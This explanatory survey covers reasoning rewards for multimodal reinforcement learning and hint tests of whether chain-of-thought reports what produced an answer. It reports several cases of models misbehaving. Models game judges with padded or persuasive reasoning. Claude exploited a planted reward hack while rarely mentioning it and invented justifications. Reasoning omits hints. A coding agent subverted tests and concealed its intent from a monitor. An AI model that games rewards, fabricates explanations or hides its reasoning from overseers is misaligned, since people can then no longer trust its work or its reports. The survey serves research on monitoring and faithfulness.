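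*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used much harder problems, from the MATH dataset, and far more feedback. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the probabilities to score the whole solution. Given many solutions to each problem, all written by a version of GPT-4, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent school and competition exams, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

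Lightman and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with DeepMind's result to the amount of data. In their experiments, a little feedback on steps worked about as well as a lot of feedback on answers, and with more labels, feedback on steps worked better.

They did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so it could not learn what the reward model overlooks. To get more out of each label, they mostly gave labellers solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that had wrong answers, and they found enough of these for ten rounds of labelling. Reinforcement learning with such a reward model would push a model towards writing these solutions.

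### Ranking the right responses together

In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang of the University of Notre Dame tested three graders of reasoning in multimodal reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, sampling eight responses per question. They added a reward for the reasoning, given by one of the graders, to the usual reward of 1 for a right answer, and weighted the two equally.

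The first was a learned step model, a 7-billion-parameter network that takes the picture as input and marks each step true or false. The reward is the share of steps marked true. Its benefit faded as training went on, and Jia and colleagues think the responses of the model being trained drifted away from the kind of text the step model had learned to judge. Lightman and colleagues had not tested this situation.

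The second was a general language model, gpt-oss-20b, which read one response at a time, wrote a short assessment and gave a score from 0 to 1. It worked better but took a lot of compute, because every question needed eight separate judgements, and its score for the same response varied between readings. It also had no access to the picture and was instructed not to count a plausible claim about the picture as an error, so B's miscounts would pass.

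Another possible problem with both graders is that the reward formula, as written, adds their scores even when the answer is wrong. A wrong answer can therefore receive as much reward as a right one, as with the additive reward that Kancheti and colleagues tried. This could partly explain why accuracy hardly improved with the step model.

For the third grader, Jia and colleagues used the same language model differently. It receives the question, the reference answer and all the right responses at once, and sorts the responses into ranks, with ties allowed. If *K* responses are right, and a response has *b* others ranked below it and *c* others tied with it, its ranking reward is

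$$r_{\text{rank}} = \frac{b + c/2}{K - 1} - \frac{1}{2}$$

The fraction is the share of comparisons a response wins, counting a tie as half a win, as in *Pref-GRPO*. But the judge reads the responses together once instead of comparing every pair separately, and it can declare ties, which UnifiedReward-Think cannot. The average share is always one half, so ranking only moves reward from weaker correct responses to stronger ones. A correct response earns between 0.5 and 1.5 in total, and a wrong one earns 0.

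The table applies this to four of the cup responses. A judge that cannot see the photograph should rank A and B equally, and E, whose reasoning leads to 2, below them.

| Response | Reasoning leads to | Answer | Ranking reward | Total | Advantage | Advantage, answer-only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | 1.25 | +0.94 | +0.58 |
| B | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | 1.25 | +0.94 | +0.58 |
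| E | 2 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.47 | +0.58 |
| D | 2 | 2 | none | 0 | −1.41 | −1.73 |

Training now discourages E, which GRPO-CARE only left alone. B still does as well as A.

The judge's influence depends on how many responses are correct. If only one is, there is nothing to rank, and a lucky guess keeps its large advantage. If all eight are, the ranking alone determines their advantages. If the judge then ties seven and ranks the eighth below them, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, whether its flaw is a serious error or an awkward sentence.

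Jia and colleagues tested the trained models on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. A separate judge, also working from text alone, decided whether the reasoning supported the answer.

| Training | Right answers (%) | Right, with consistent reasoning (%) | Right, with inconsistent reasoning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.0 | 47.3 | 1.7 |
| Answer-only GRPO | 53.6 | 47.4 | 6.2 |
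| With the step model | 49.1 | 46.8 | 2.3 |
| With scores given one at a time | 53.8 | 52.3 | 1.5 |
| With ranking | 55.9 | 54.7 | 1.2 |

Nearly all of the right answers that answer-only GRPO added came with reasoning that did not support them. The step model removed most of that inconsistency, but the accuracy gain disappeared too. Ranking gave the best result in every column. Its lead over scoring responses one at a time is 2.1 points of accuracy, or about 50 questions out of 2,500, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The comparison also mixes two changes, since the ranking judge both compares responses and rewards only right ones. A judge that rewarded only right responses but scored them one at a time would separate the two effects.

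The 510 questions without answer options are a useful check because guessing is harder on them. Ranking and answer-only training both scored 44.7% on them, though ranking cut the share of inconsistent responses from 14.7% to 2.8%. All of ranking's extra accuracy came from multiple-choice questions, where it scored 58.7% and answer-only training scored 55.8%.

Jia and colleagues also argue that ranking is more stable. They had the judge grade the same responses to 500 questions four times, and the variance of the rewards was 0.016 with ranking and 0.026 with separate scores. Part of this difference may come from the wrong responses, which always get a ranking reward of zero. Low variance also doesn't rule out bias, because a judge that always ranked the longest response first would have no variance.

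Another experiment, by Jia and colleagues, supports DeepMind's caution about the kind of problem. After GRPO training on GSM8K, the word problems from the 2022 study, the model's inconsistency on the multimodal benchmarks fell from 5.0% to 3.4%. After training on questions about images, it rose to 8.2%. Accuracy was similar, at 52.0% and 52.9% respectively. The two datasets differ in many ways besides how easily a model can guess the answers, so this evidence is only suggestive.

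### A rubric with the answer on top

*Genesis* (2026), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the company Xiaohongshu and other institutions, replaces the single grade with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge scores separately. To create the synthetic training data, an image generator edits a picture so that the answer to a question changes, then Gemini 3.1 Pro receives the new answer and writes a short reference solution. The judge is Qwen3-32B, a text-only language model.

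The rubric has three criteria, each scored from 0 to 1. Logical validity is whether each step follows from the steps before it. Completeness is the share of the reference solution's steps that have a counterpart in the response, in the same order. Process consistency means that neighbouring steps do not contradict each other or go in circles, which is narrower than the sense of consistency used so far. A weighted sum of the three gives the rubric reward, and the total is

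$$R = \alpha_{\text{ans}} R_{\text{ans}} + \alpha_{\text{rub}} R_{\text{rub}} + \alpha_{\text{fmt}} R_{\text{fmt}}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{ans}} > \alpha_{\text{rub}} > \alpha_{\text{fmt}}$$

The weights add up to one, but the paper does not give their values. With illustrative weights of 0.6 for the answer, 0.3 for the rubric and 0.1 for the format, four responses in the correct format score as follows.

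| Answer | Reasoning | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Perfect | 1.0 | +1.34 |
| Right | Worthless | 0.7 | +0.45 |
| Wrong | Perfect | 0.4 | −0.45 |
| Wrong | Worthless | 0.1 | −1.34 |

Among responses in the same format, a wrong answer never ranks above a right one, however impressive its reasoning, so a model cannot gain reward by sacrificing accuracy to fool the judge. The reward also distinguishes between wrong answers. C, which reasons soundly before making a mistake, scores higher than D if the judge detects D's miscount.

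But because of the ordering, training still reinforces a response with worthless reasoning when its answer is right and enough of the group is wrong. This happens in the table, where the same response would have had an advantage of −1.73 if the other three had all been right with perfect reasoning. So the rubric corrects bad reasoning mainly on questions the model already answers well. It hardly changes what training reinforces on hard questions, where lucky answers matter most.

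The judge doesn't check the picture either. B's steps follow from one another without contradiction, so only completeness could lower its score, and that depends on whether the similarity measure counts "four red cups" as a match for "three red cups".

The 32-billion-parameter *Genesis* model was trained from Qwen3-VL-32B and beats it by 18.6 points on MMMU-Pro (difficult questions from many academic subjects), and by 8.4 on EMMA and 5.0 on LogicVista, two tests of visual reasoning. The paper presents these gains as evidence that the rubric works, but its own comparison with answer-only training, on the same data and with the same optimiser, does not support that claim for the MMMU-Pro gain, the largest of the three.

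| 32B model | Before training | Answer-only | With rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro | 47.9 | 66.42 | 66.47 |
| MMMU | 68.2 | 75.22 | 75.44 |
| MathVista | 82.9 | 82.20 | 82.40 |
| EMMA | 38.1 | 45.23 | 46.48 |
| LogicVista | 63.5 | 66.22 | 68.46 |

The rubric added 0.05 points on MMMU-Pro. It added more on EMMA and LogicVista, and 1.5 points on a set of simpler questions derived from ZeroBench, a very hard benchmark. On ZeroBench itself, the models with and without the rubric both scored 3. The rubric never hurt accuracy, but most of the improvement came from the synthetic training data. The researchers measured only answers, so whether the rubric improved the reasoning is unknown.

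### Step scores without a judge

The reward in StructReward does not need a judge or a learned reward model during training. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, take solutions from VisualPRM400K, an existing dataset with labels for each step, and keep one reference solution per problem with only its correct steps. The model must write numbered steps, each ending in a marked result such as a number or an expression. Simple code then compares results. It goes through the model's steps in order and looks for a reference step with an equivalent result, never going back or using a reference step twice. The process reward is

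$$R_{\text{rule}} = \frac{\text{steps in the response whose result matches}}{\text{steps in the response}}$$

The full reward gives 0.10 for the format, 0.25 for a right answer, and up to 0.75 for matching steps if the answer is right. The step reward increases by 15% if the last step's result equals the final answer. A right answer without any matching steps gets 0.35, and one with perfect, consistent steps gets about 1.21. A wrong answer gets at most 0.10. Steps count for much more among right answers than they do under the illustrative *Genesis* weights, but they don't count at all if the answer is wrong.

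Suppose the reference results for the cups are 3 (red), 2 (blue) and 1 (the difference). A new response, G, has a single step, "The difference is 1".

| Response | Results of its steps | Share matched | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3, 2, 1 | 3 of 3 | 1.21 |
| B | 4, 3, 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.93 |
| E | 3, 1, 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.85 |
| G | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1.21 |

B gets credit for its "three blue cups" because the code compares only the number, and the reference counts three red cups. Such accidental matches are likely with small counts and much rarer with results like 7.5 cm.

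G is more worrying, because it earns the full reward without showing any work. Li and colleagues correctly point out that adding irrelevant steps cannot raise a model's reward, since each one lowers the share of steps that match. But leaving out steps that might not match raises the share, and the format doesn't require more than one step. (*Genesis* divides by the number of steps in the reference, so G would lose most of its completeness score there.) The model first learns to imitate solutions of 3 to 12 steps, and a penalty keeps it near that starting point, which may prevent such shortening. Li and colleagues do not report how many steps the trained models write.

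The method can also undervalue good reasoning, because a response that reaches the answer by a valid route other than the reference's will have intermediate results that don't match. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the reward as agreement with one validated solution rather than proof that the reasoning is right.

They report an average gain of 4.0 points over Qwen3-VL-Instruct, across models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters and four benchmarks. The baseline models had none of this training, which includes much more than the step reward. The model first imitates 5,000 worked solutions. After each round of reinforcement learning, it practises judging its own responses and choosing the better of two. It also practises finding an error that a stronger language model has planted in a correct solution.

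The paper does not isolate the effect of the step reward, which would require a run with the same procedure and an answer-only reward. Its tests that remove one component, run on the 4-billion-parameter model, all keep the step reward. The full method averaged 64.4%, compared with 60.3% for the untrained model, 63.0% without the planted errors and 63.5% without the judging practice. If these effects simply add up, the imitation stage, the reward for right answers and the step reward together account for about 1.8 of the 4.1 points gained. In the closest comparisons from other methods, the rubric in *Genesis* added between 0 and 2.2 points to answer-only training, and Perception-R1's list of visual facts added about 1.4 in its own experiments. A similar gain from StructReward's step reward is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

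### What judges of reasoning get wrong

StructReward's matching code makes predictable mistakes, whereas the mistakes of a judge that reads reasoning depend on how the reasoning is written, which the model being trained controls.

Several studies measure these mistakes in judges of multimodal answers. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), judges tended to prefer the more informative of two answers even when it was wrong. The more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the original test pairs, and the judges were over 65% accurate. When the researchers balanced the data so that it was wrong in half the pairs, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge that always picked the more informative answer would score 68% on the original data and 50% on the balanced data, so the judges behaved much as if they were doing that.

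*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tests explanations more directly by changing only the explanation and keeping the image, question and answer the same. On average, a plausible explanation shifted the judges' verdicts about as much as one written to persuade. This is a serious problem for a reasoning reward, because ordinary training already produces plausible explanations, so a model need not learn to persuade in order to mislead the judge.

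Length also affects judges' scores, although its effect is harder to separate from that of quality. In *MM-CRITIC* (2025), which grades written critiques of multimodal answers, the judge gave higher scores to longer critiques, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL outscored the 72-billion-parameter version. Longer critiques often contain more careful reasoning, so some of the extra credit may be deserved. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) describes a cleaner test, which pairs a correct answer with no reasoning against a long, wrong chain of thought from a strong model.

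Not every judge favours longer answers. Among the text judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026), three models favoured answers padded with extra words (by 0.24 to 0.44 on the study's scale), GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04), and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version (−0.12), so developers have to test the particular judge they use. Having the judge reason before deciding may help. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), reasoning raised the share of cases in which a text judge's verdict was stable against distractions such as answer order from 83–91% to 91–94%. Those ranges exclude length, where the judge was least stable, at only 73.9% without reasoning. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) also finds that multimodal judges capable of reasoning tend to do better than their base versions.

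*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. In GRPO, a bias matters only if it differs between responses, but then even a small one can have a large effect. If four responses are all correct and equally well reasoned, but one is padded and the judge overrates its reasoning by 0.2, the padding adds only 0.06 to its reward under the illustrative *Genesis* weights. The padded response still gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, because nothing else separates the four. Ranking has the same weakness because it reduces the noise in the judge's verdicts but not the bias.

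The evidence that models in training exploit judges comes mostly from work on text. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that He and colleagues saw models write long evaluations of their own work that fooled the judge checking the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a finding by Mahmoud and colleagues that models learn to meet a rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of their responses declines. There is less evidence for multimodal models, although the Perception-R1 runs with weaker judges are a likely case. Some laboratories avoid the problem by not showing graders the chain of thought.

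*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a practical way to detect when a model is learning to exploit the judge used in training. Every 20 training steps, that judge and a stronger one from another model family grade the same responses. If one judge is simply more lenient, the gap between their scores stays constant. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is exploiting the training judge. The stronger judge can also be wrong, and if both judges reward padded reasoning, both scores will rise and the test will miss the problem. As a remedy, the paper proposes randomly leaving out some of the rubric's criteria at each step, so that the model doesn't train against a fixed list.

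Of the two multimodal methods here that use a judge, *Prioritizing the Best* comes closest to such a test. Jia and colleagues tracked inconsistency throughout training with a judge given different instructions from the one that assigned the reward. Inconsistency stayed low with ranking, which is some evidence against exploitation, but the second judge checked only whether the reasoning matched the answer. It would not have detected reasoning that had become longer, more confident or less faithful to the image.

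## Hint tests: does the written reasoning report what produced the answer?

None of the judges and consistency rewards described so far can show that the reasoning produced the answer. To find out whether it did, researchers have to change something and see what happens to the answer.

The most common change is to plant a hint in the question. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) found that cues such as a suggested answer shifted models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning instead, for example by cutting it short or adding mistakes, and found that answers depended on it much more in some tasks than in others.

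### One question, with and without a hint

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the colour of an eight-sided polygon in a drawing. The right answer was D, purple.

1. The model answers the plain question. It chose D.
2. The model answers the same question with a hint that favours a wrong option, here C, red. The polygon and the options stay the same.
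3. If the answer moves to the hinted option, the question counts. The model switched to C.
4. A person or another model reads the reasoning and looks for a mention of the hint. This time there was none, and the reasoning simply reported that the polygon was red.

Over many questions, this gives an admission rate:

$$\text{admission rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{switched answers}}$$

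If a hint makes 40 answers out of 100 switch to the hinted option and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those, the measured rate is 25%. Some of the switches may be random, because a model that samples its answers sometimes changes them between runs, and with four options a random change lands on the hinted one a third of the time. The hint didn't cause those switches, so the reasoning shouldn't be expected to mention it, and the true rate may be a little higher than the measured one.

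A model can have a high admission rate and still often be misled by hints. If it follows 90% of hints and admits doing so 80% of the time, it changes its answer without admitting it on 18% of the questions. A model that follows 10% of hints and never admits it does this on only 10%.

### Anthropic's study of Claude and DeepSeek-R1

Anthropic published the best-known hint test, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, in April 2025. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU (undergraduate to professional knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science), using six types of hint. Some were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, or made-up metadata containing the answer. Others involved something improper, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by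 the answer and a note that the model could choose whether to use it. Some hints pointed to the right option and some to a wrong one.

Averaged over the hint types, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the model had used it, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Mentions of the hint also tended to be rarer on harder questions.

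The researchers had noticed that reasoning which omitted the hint seldom helped the model reach its answer. They expected that training on problems where a model needs its reasoning would make the reasoning more informative, including about hints. So they trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult maths and coding problems, with a reward based only on the answer. At first the admission rate rose, by a relative 63% on one set of test questions and 41% on the other. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, even with much more training. The starting rate would therefore have been somewhere between 12% and 20%.

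In another experiment, Anthropic planted errors in the reward. The training questions came with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a snippet of grading code that named it, and Anthropic rewarded Claude for choosing that option. Claude learned to choose it on more than 99% of prompts. In more than half of the training environments, its reasoning mentioned the planted error less than 2% of the time, and it often made up an argument for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's example, a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer comes with a hint that points to fish, and the model writes a long explanation of why fish is correct.

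This reward depended only on the answer, so it favoured neither admitting the shortcut nor hiding it. The low rate shows that a model can learn a shortcut thoroughly and still hardly ever mention it in its reasoning, even when nobody has trained the reasoning to look good.

### Newer text models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on twelve open models with 498 questions from the same two sources. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and a Claude model that read the reasoning found an admission of the hint's influence in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was almost unrelated to model size.

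| Hint | Answers changed | Admitted (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9 |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| Someone got the answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4 |

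DeepSeek-R1's admission rate was 74.8% in Young's study, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of admission, and the model may have changed between the two studies.

The measured rates depend heavily on the choice of judge. Young also scored the same responses with a search for key phrases, followed by a vote of three language models on the unclear cases. This raised the overall rate from the Claude judge's 69.7% to 82.6%. The rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%, which moved it from second lowest to highest, probably because the search accepts any mention of the professor, while the Claude judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. The ranking in the table is therefore less reliable than the number of cases suggests.

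How often models acknowledge the hint also depends on whether one reads the reasoning trace or the final answer shown to the user. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. They also gave the models information about the user's preferences. Mentioning those preferences did not count as an admission unless the reasoning also stated an intention to tailor the answer to them.

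In all 15 models, admission was rarer when this information came back from a tool, for instance as the user's emails, than when the same text appeared in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Admission was also rarer when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when it read a summary. Stating in the system prompt that someone would monitor the reasoning did not reliably close the gap between tool results and user messages.

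### Cues in pictures

A thicker box around one object is also a cue that a model has to infer, and models seldom mention it. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) tested vision-language models, which take in images and text and write text, on 100 questions about which of two marked objects in a photograph is closer to the camera. The text cues were a hint beside the question, asterisks around one option, and the order of the options. The matching image cues were a hint written on the picture, a thicker box around one object, and the objects' left-right arrangement.

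Each question came in two versions, with the cue favouring the right answer in one and the wrong answer in the other. The researchers took the pairs where the model was right in the first version and wrong in the second, and had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning as relying on the cue, mentioning it but setting it aside, or not mentioning it.

The models' written reasoning reported reliance on text cues more often than on the matching image cues. It almost never reported reliance on the thickness of a box or the position of an object, even when these had changed the answers. Such reports were far more common in reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning (QVQ, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and o4-mini) than in the other models, where the rate was practically zero.

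The comparison between training methods is imperfect. Balasubramanian and colleagues count VLM-R1 among the models trained by imitation, but its developers trained it with GRPO, and its reasoning also almost never acknowledged the hints. The reinforcement learning group includes every commercial model in the study, so other differences between the models may explain part of the gap. For o4-mini, the researchers could read only a summary of the reasoning.

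They also studied cues that were already in the images. In one dataset, the task is to tell whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and the background can mislead the model. In the other, the task is to tell whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and gender can mislead the model because most blond people in the pictures are women. Across the twelve models, the written reasoning reported relying on the background in 41% to 94% of cases. It reported relying on gender in 1% of cases for QVQ and never for the other eleven.

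The size of the influence doesn't explain this difference. The misleading background lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 97% to 90%, and the misleading gender lowered it from 92% to 87%, but its reasoning acknowledged the first in 70% of cases and the second in none. The background is also part of the picture, so a cue can be visual and still appear in the reasoning. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models name the cues that seem reasonable to use. A lake is a sensible clue to the kind of bird, whereas admitting to judging hair colour by gender would look like a mistake.

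In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar and colleagues compared a misleading image cue alone with the same cue plus misleading text, using the polygon drawings and a set of recoloured photographs. The table covers only pictures that a model got right without cues. "Named" means that the reasoning for a misled answer mentioned at least one cue.

| Model and pictures | Pictures | Misled by image cue | Named | Misled by both cues | Named |
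| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, polygons | 50 | 44 | 4 | 49 | 43 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, polygons | 48 | 8 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, polygons | 33 | 31 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| Gemma3-4B, polygons | 18 | 15 | 8 | 16 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, photographs | 68 | 19 | 0 | 57 | 7 or 8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, photographs | 45 | 0 | – | 8 | 6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, photographs | 41 | 12 | 0 | 27 | 13 |
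| Gemma3-4B, photographs | 26 | 8 | 1 | 24 | 1 |

Adding the text cue made every model easier to mislead, but usually made its reasoning more likely to mention a cue. On the polygons, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors rose from 44 to 49, while those where its reasoning mentioned no cue fell from 40 to 6. A model can therefore mention hints more often while getting worse at ignoring them. Of the 49 errors, the reasoning named only the text cue in 35, only the image cue in 3 and both in 5, which fits the earlier finding that models mention text cues more readily. But InternVL3.5-8B named the image cue in 27 of its 31 errors on the polygons and in none of its 12 on the photographs, so the rate depends heavily on the model and the type of image.

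Asking the model to list its evidence and acknowledge any cues did not make it more careful. On 40 polygon drawings, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's silent errors fell from 6 to 0, but it still followed the cue on 39. Across twelve combinations of model and task, the instruction increased errors in seven and reduced them in three.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also ran small tests on commercial models from 2026, again with misleading image and text cues together. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed the cues on 20 of 42 polygon drawings and named a cue each time. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed them on 15 of 36 and named none in two of those cases. GPT-6 Luna followed them on 12 of 34 and named none in six. On 22 questions about art style or visual similarity, GPT-6 Luna followed the cues 19 times and never named them. It followed none on the recoloured photographs. The samples are too small to rank the models, but silent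 errors still occur.

### Changing the picture or the reasoning

In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026) removed part of the input instead of adding a hint. They had an image editor erase one object, such as a backpack, from each of several thousand photographs, and compared eight open models' answers before and after. They measured the shift in a model's answers as half the sum of the absolute changes in the answers' probabilities. For example, if the probabilities of four options go from 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% to 30%, 60%, 5% and 5%, the shift is 0.4.

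Faithful reasoning should mention the object more often when removing the object causes a large shift. Menzat and colleagues therefore measure the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the reasoning mentions the object. They don't rely on a simpler pass-or-fail score because it fails a response only when the top answer changes and the reasoning doesn't mention the object. If removals change 5% of the answers, a model that never mentions the object still scores 95%.

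The reasoning was an unreliable guide to what influenced the answer. It sometimes omitted the object when removing it caused a large shift and mentioned it when the shift was small. Explanations that the models wrote after answering tracked the shifts better than reasoning written beforehand. This is surprising because an explanation written afterwards cannot have produced the answer. It also shows a limit of the measure, which tests whether the text names what influenced the answer, not whether the text itself influenced it. The editing was also imperfect, with the edit and its description correct in 88% of 141 checked examples.

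If a model's answer hardly depends on the picture, a careful description of the picture can't fully explain the answer. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered up to 75% of the visual evidence and found that the models' accuracy dropped only marginally. The paper attributes this to clues in the wording and format of the questions, to which large commercial models such as GPT-4o were especially sensitive.

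In another test, Rahimiakbar and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B a set of 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues, replaced its reasoning with different texts, and had it answer.

| Text before the answer | Right answers out of 50 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0 |
| Its own reasoning, written with the misleading cues | 3 |
| Its own reasoning, written without the cues | 30 |
| Only the answer it gave without the cues | 38 |
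| Reasoning written without the cues, with the answer taken out | 1 |

In this experiment the model mainly copied the conclusion, even when the suggested answer was wrong. The jump from 3 to 30 does not prove that the reasoning drives the answer, because giving the model only the answer worked better, and giving it the reasoning without the answer had almost no effect. GRPO-CARE and ACRE lacked this kind of control. However, the edited reasoning mostly contained general remarks about strategy, so more specific observations about the picture might have helped.

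Some newer models include pictures in their reasoning, which allows a more direct test. In *Visual Scaffolding* (2026), a model inserts selected features of the image between the sentences of its reasoning. When the researchers replaced all of these with features from other parts of the same image, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 2.4% on counting questions and from 59.4% to 2.8% on path questions. This happened even though the original image stayed available, so the answers depended heavily on the inserted features.

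However, a model can depend on a step without benefiting much from it. *See2Think* (2026) corrupted the intermediate images that GPT-5.5, o3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B used while reasoning. Some images helped the model little when correct but strongly changed its decisions when wrong.

### What silence about a hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A language model's answer results from a vast number of parallel calculations, and a few sentences can't list every influence on it. Zaman and Srivastava ran a hint test on three small text models, and in at least 80% of the switched answers the reasoning did not mention the hint. They then applied two other tests to the cases where it was not mentioned.

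One test replaced the whole reasoning with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. The other test made the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time and checked whether this changed the answer it gave without any reasoning. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the traces that could undergo this test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. This standard is lenient because a trace passes with only one such step.

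Their strongest argument concerns how the hint acts. Suppose a hint says that the answer to the cup question is 2, and the model then writes response D, "Three red, one blue; 3 − 1 = 2". D doesn't mention the hint, but the hint may have caused the miscount, and the miscount may have led to the 2. To separate this route from a direct one, Zaman and Srivastava mix the two versions of the question. Let $x$ be the plain question and $x_h$ the hinted one, let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning written for each, and let $p$ be the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions, the effects are

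$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

The indirect effect measures how far reasoning written with the hint present shifts the answer towards the hinted one after the hint is removed. With the professor hint, this effect was clearly above zero for all three models on every dataset, although the reasoning never mentioned the professor. So the reasoning influenced the answer rather than only justifying a decision already made.

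The reasoning is still not a full account of what produced the answer. A reader of D learns which count led to 2 but not why the model miscounted, and a supervisor looking for improper influence needs to know why. Part of the indirect effect may also come from a conclusion stated in the reasoning, as it did in the experiment with the recoloured photographs.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each hinted question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. With 16 samples and the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for the other two models. It hardly rose for hints in metadata or marked options. They attribute the increase to single responses leaving things out for lack of space. But a model that mentions the hint in only one of every eight responses would have an 88% chance of mentioning it at least once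 in 16 samples. The result is therefore equally consistent with a model that rarely mentions the hint, and a user normally sees only one response.

Their judge was also weak. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. The first two tests gave similar results when the researchers used only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

A model may also leave out a hint because it seems irrelevant. Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The vision-language models trained with reinforcement learning also admitted cues more often when the cues pointed away from the right answer. A hint that agrees with the rest of the reasoning leaves little to explain, while one that contradicts it creates a conflict that the model has to resolve in its reasoning.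 Rarely admitting harmless hints is therefore weak evidence that a model would also stay silent about harmful ones. Anthropic's planted errors are better evidence, because those hints were wrong and Claude still almost never mentioned them.

It is less clear whether these results carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic calls its scenarios somewhat contrived, and some models seem to suspect a test. Gema and colleagues found signs of this suspicion in 14.1% of Kimi K2.6's responses when the user's message stated a preference outright. The questions were also easy enough to answer without written reasoning. On harder tasks, a model may need to write down what it is actually doing, which would make a shortcut harder to leave out. Anthropic raises this possibility but did not test it.

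The best evidence from ordinary pictures comes from the hair colour and erased-object experiments, which planted no hints. In both, the reasoning left out things that affected the answer, so the problem is not limited to artificial hints. But these experiments can't give a rate comparable to Anthropic's. The hair colour data has no pairs of photographs that differ only in gender, so we can't tell which individual answers gender changed.

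## Reasoning graded by accident at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers read models' reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and it can expose a good deal even when it leaves out some of what influenced an answer. In March 2025, OpenAI described using a language model to monitor a coding agent's reasoning, actions and final output. The agent had to make every test pass in a partly written program, and the monitor was very good at flagging its attempts to subvert the tests. The researchers also found that penalising bad reasoning did not remove all of the misbehaviour and could lead a model to hide its intent.

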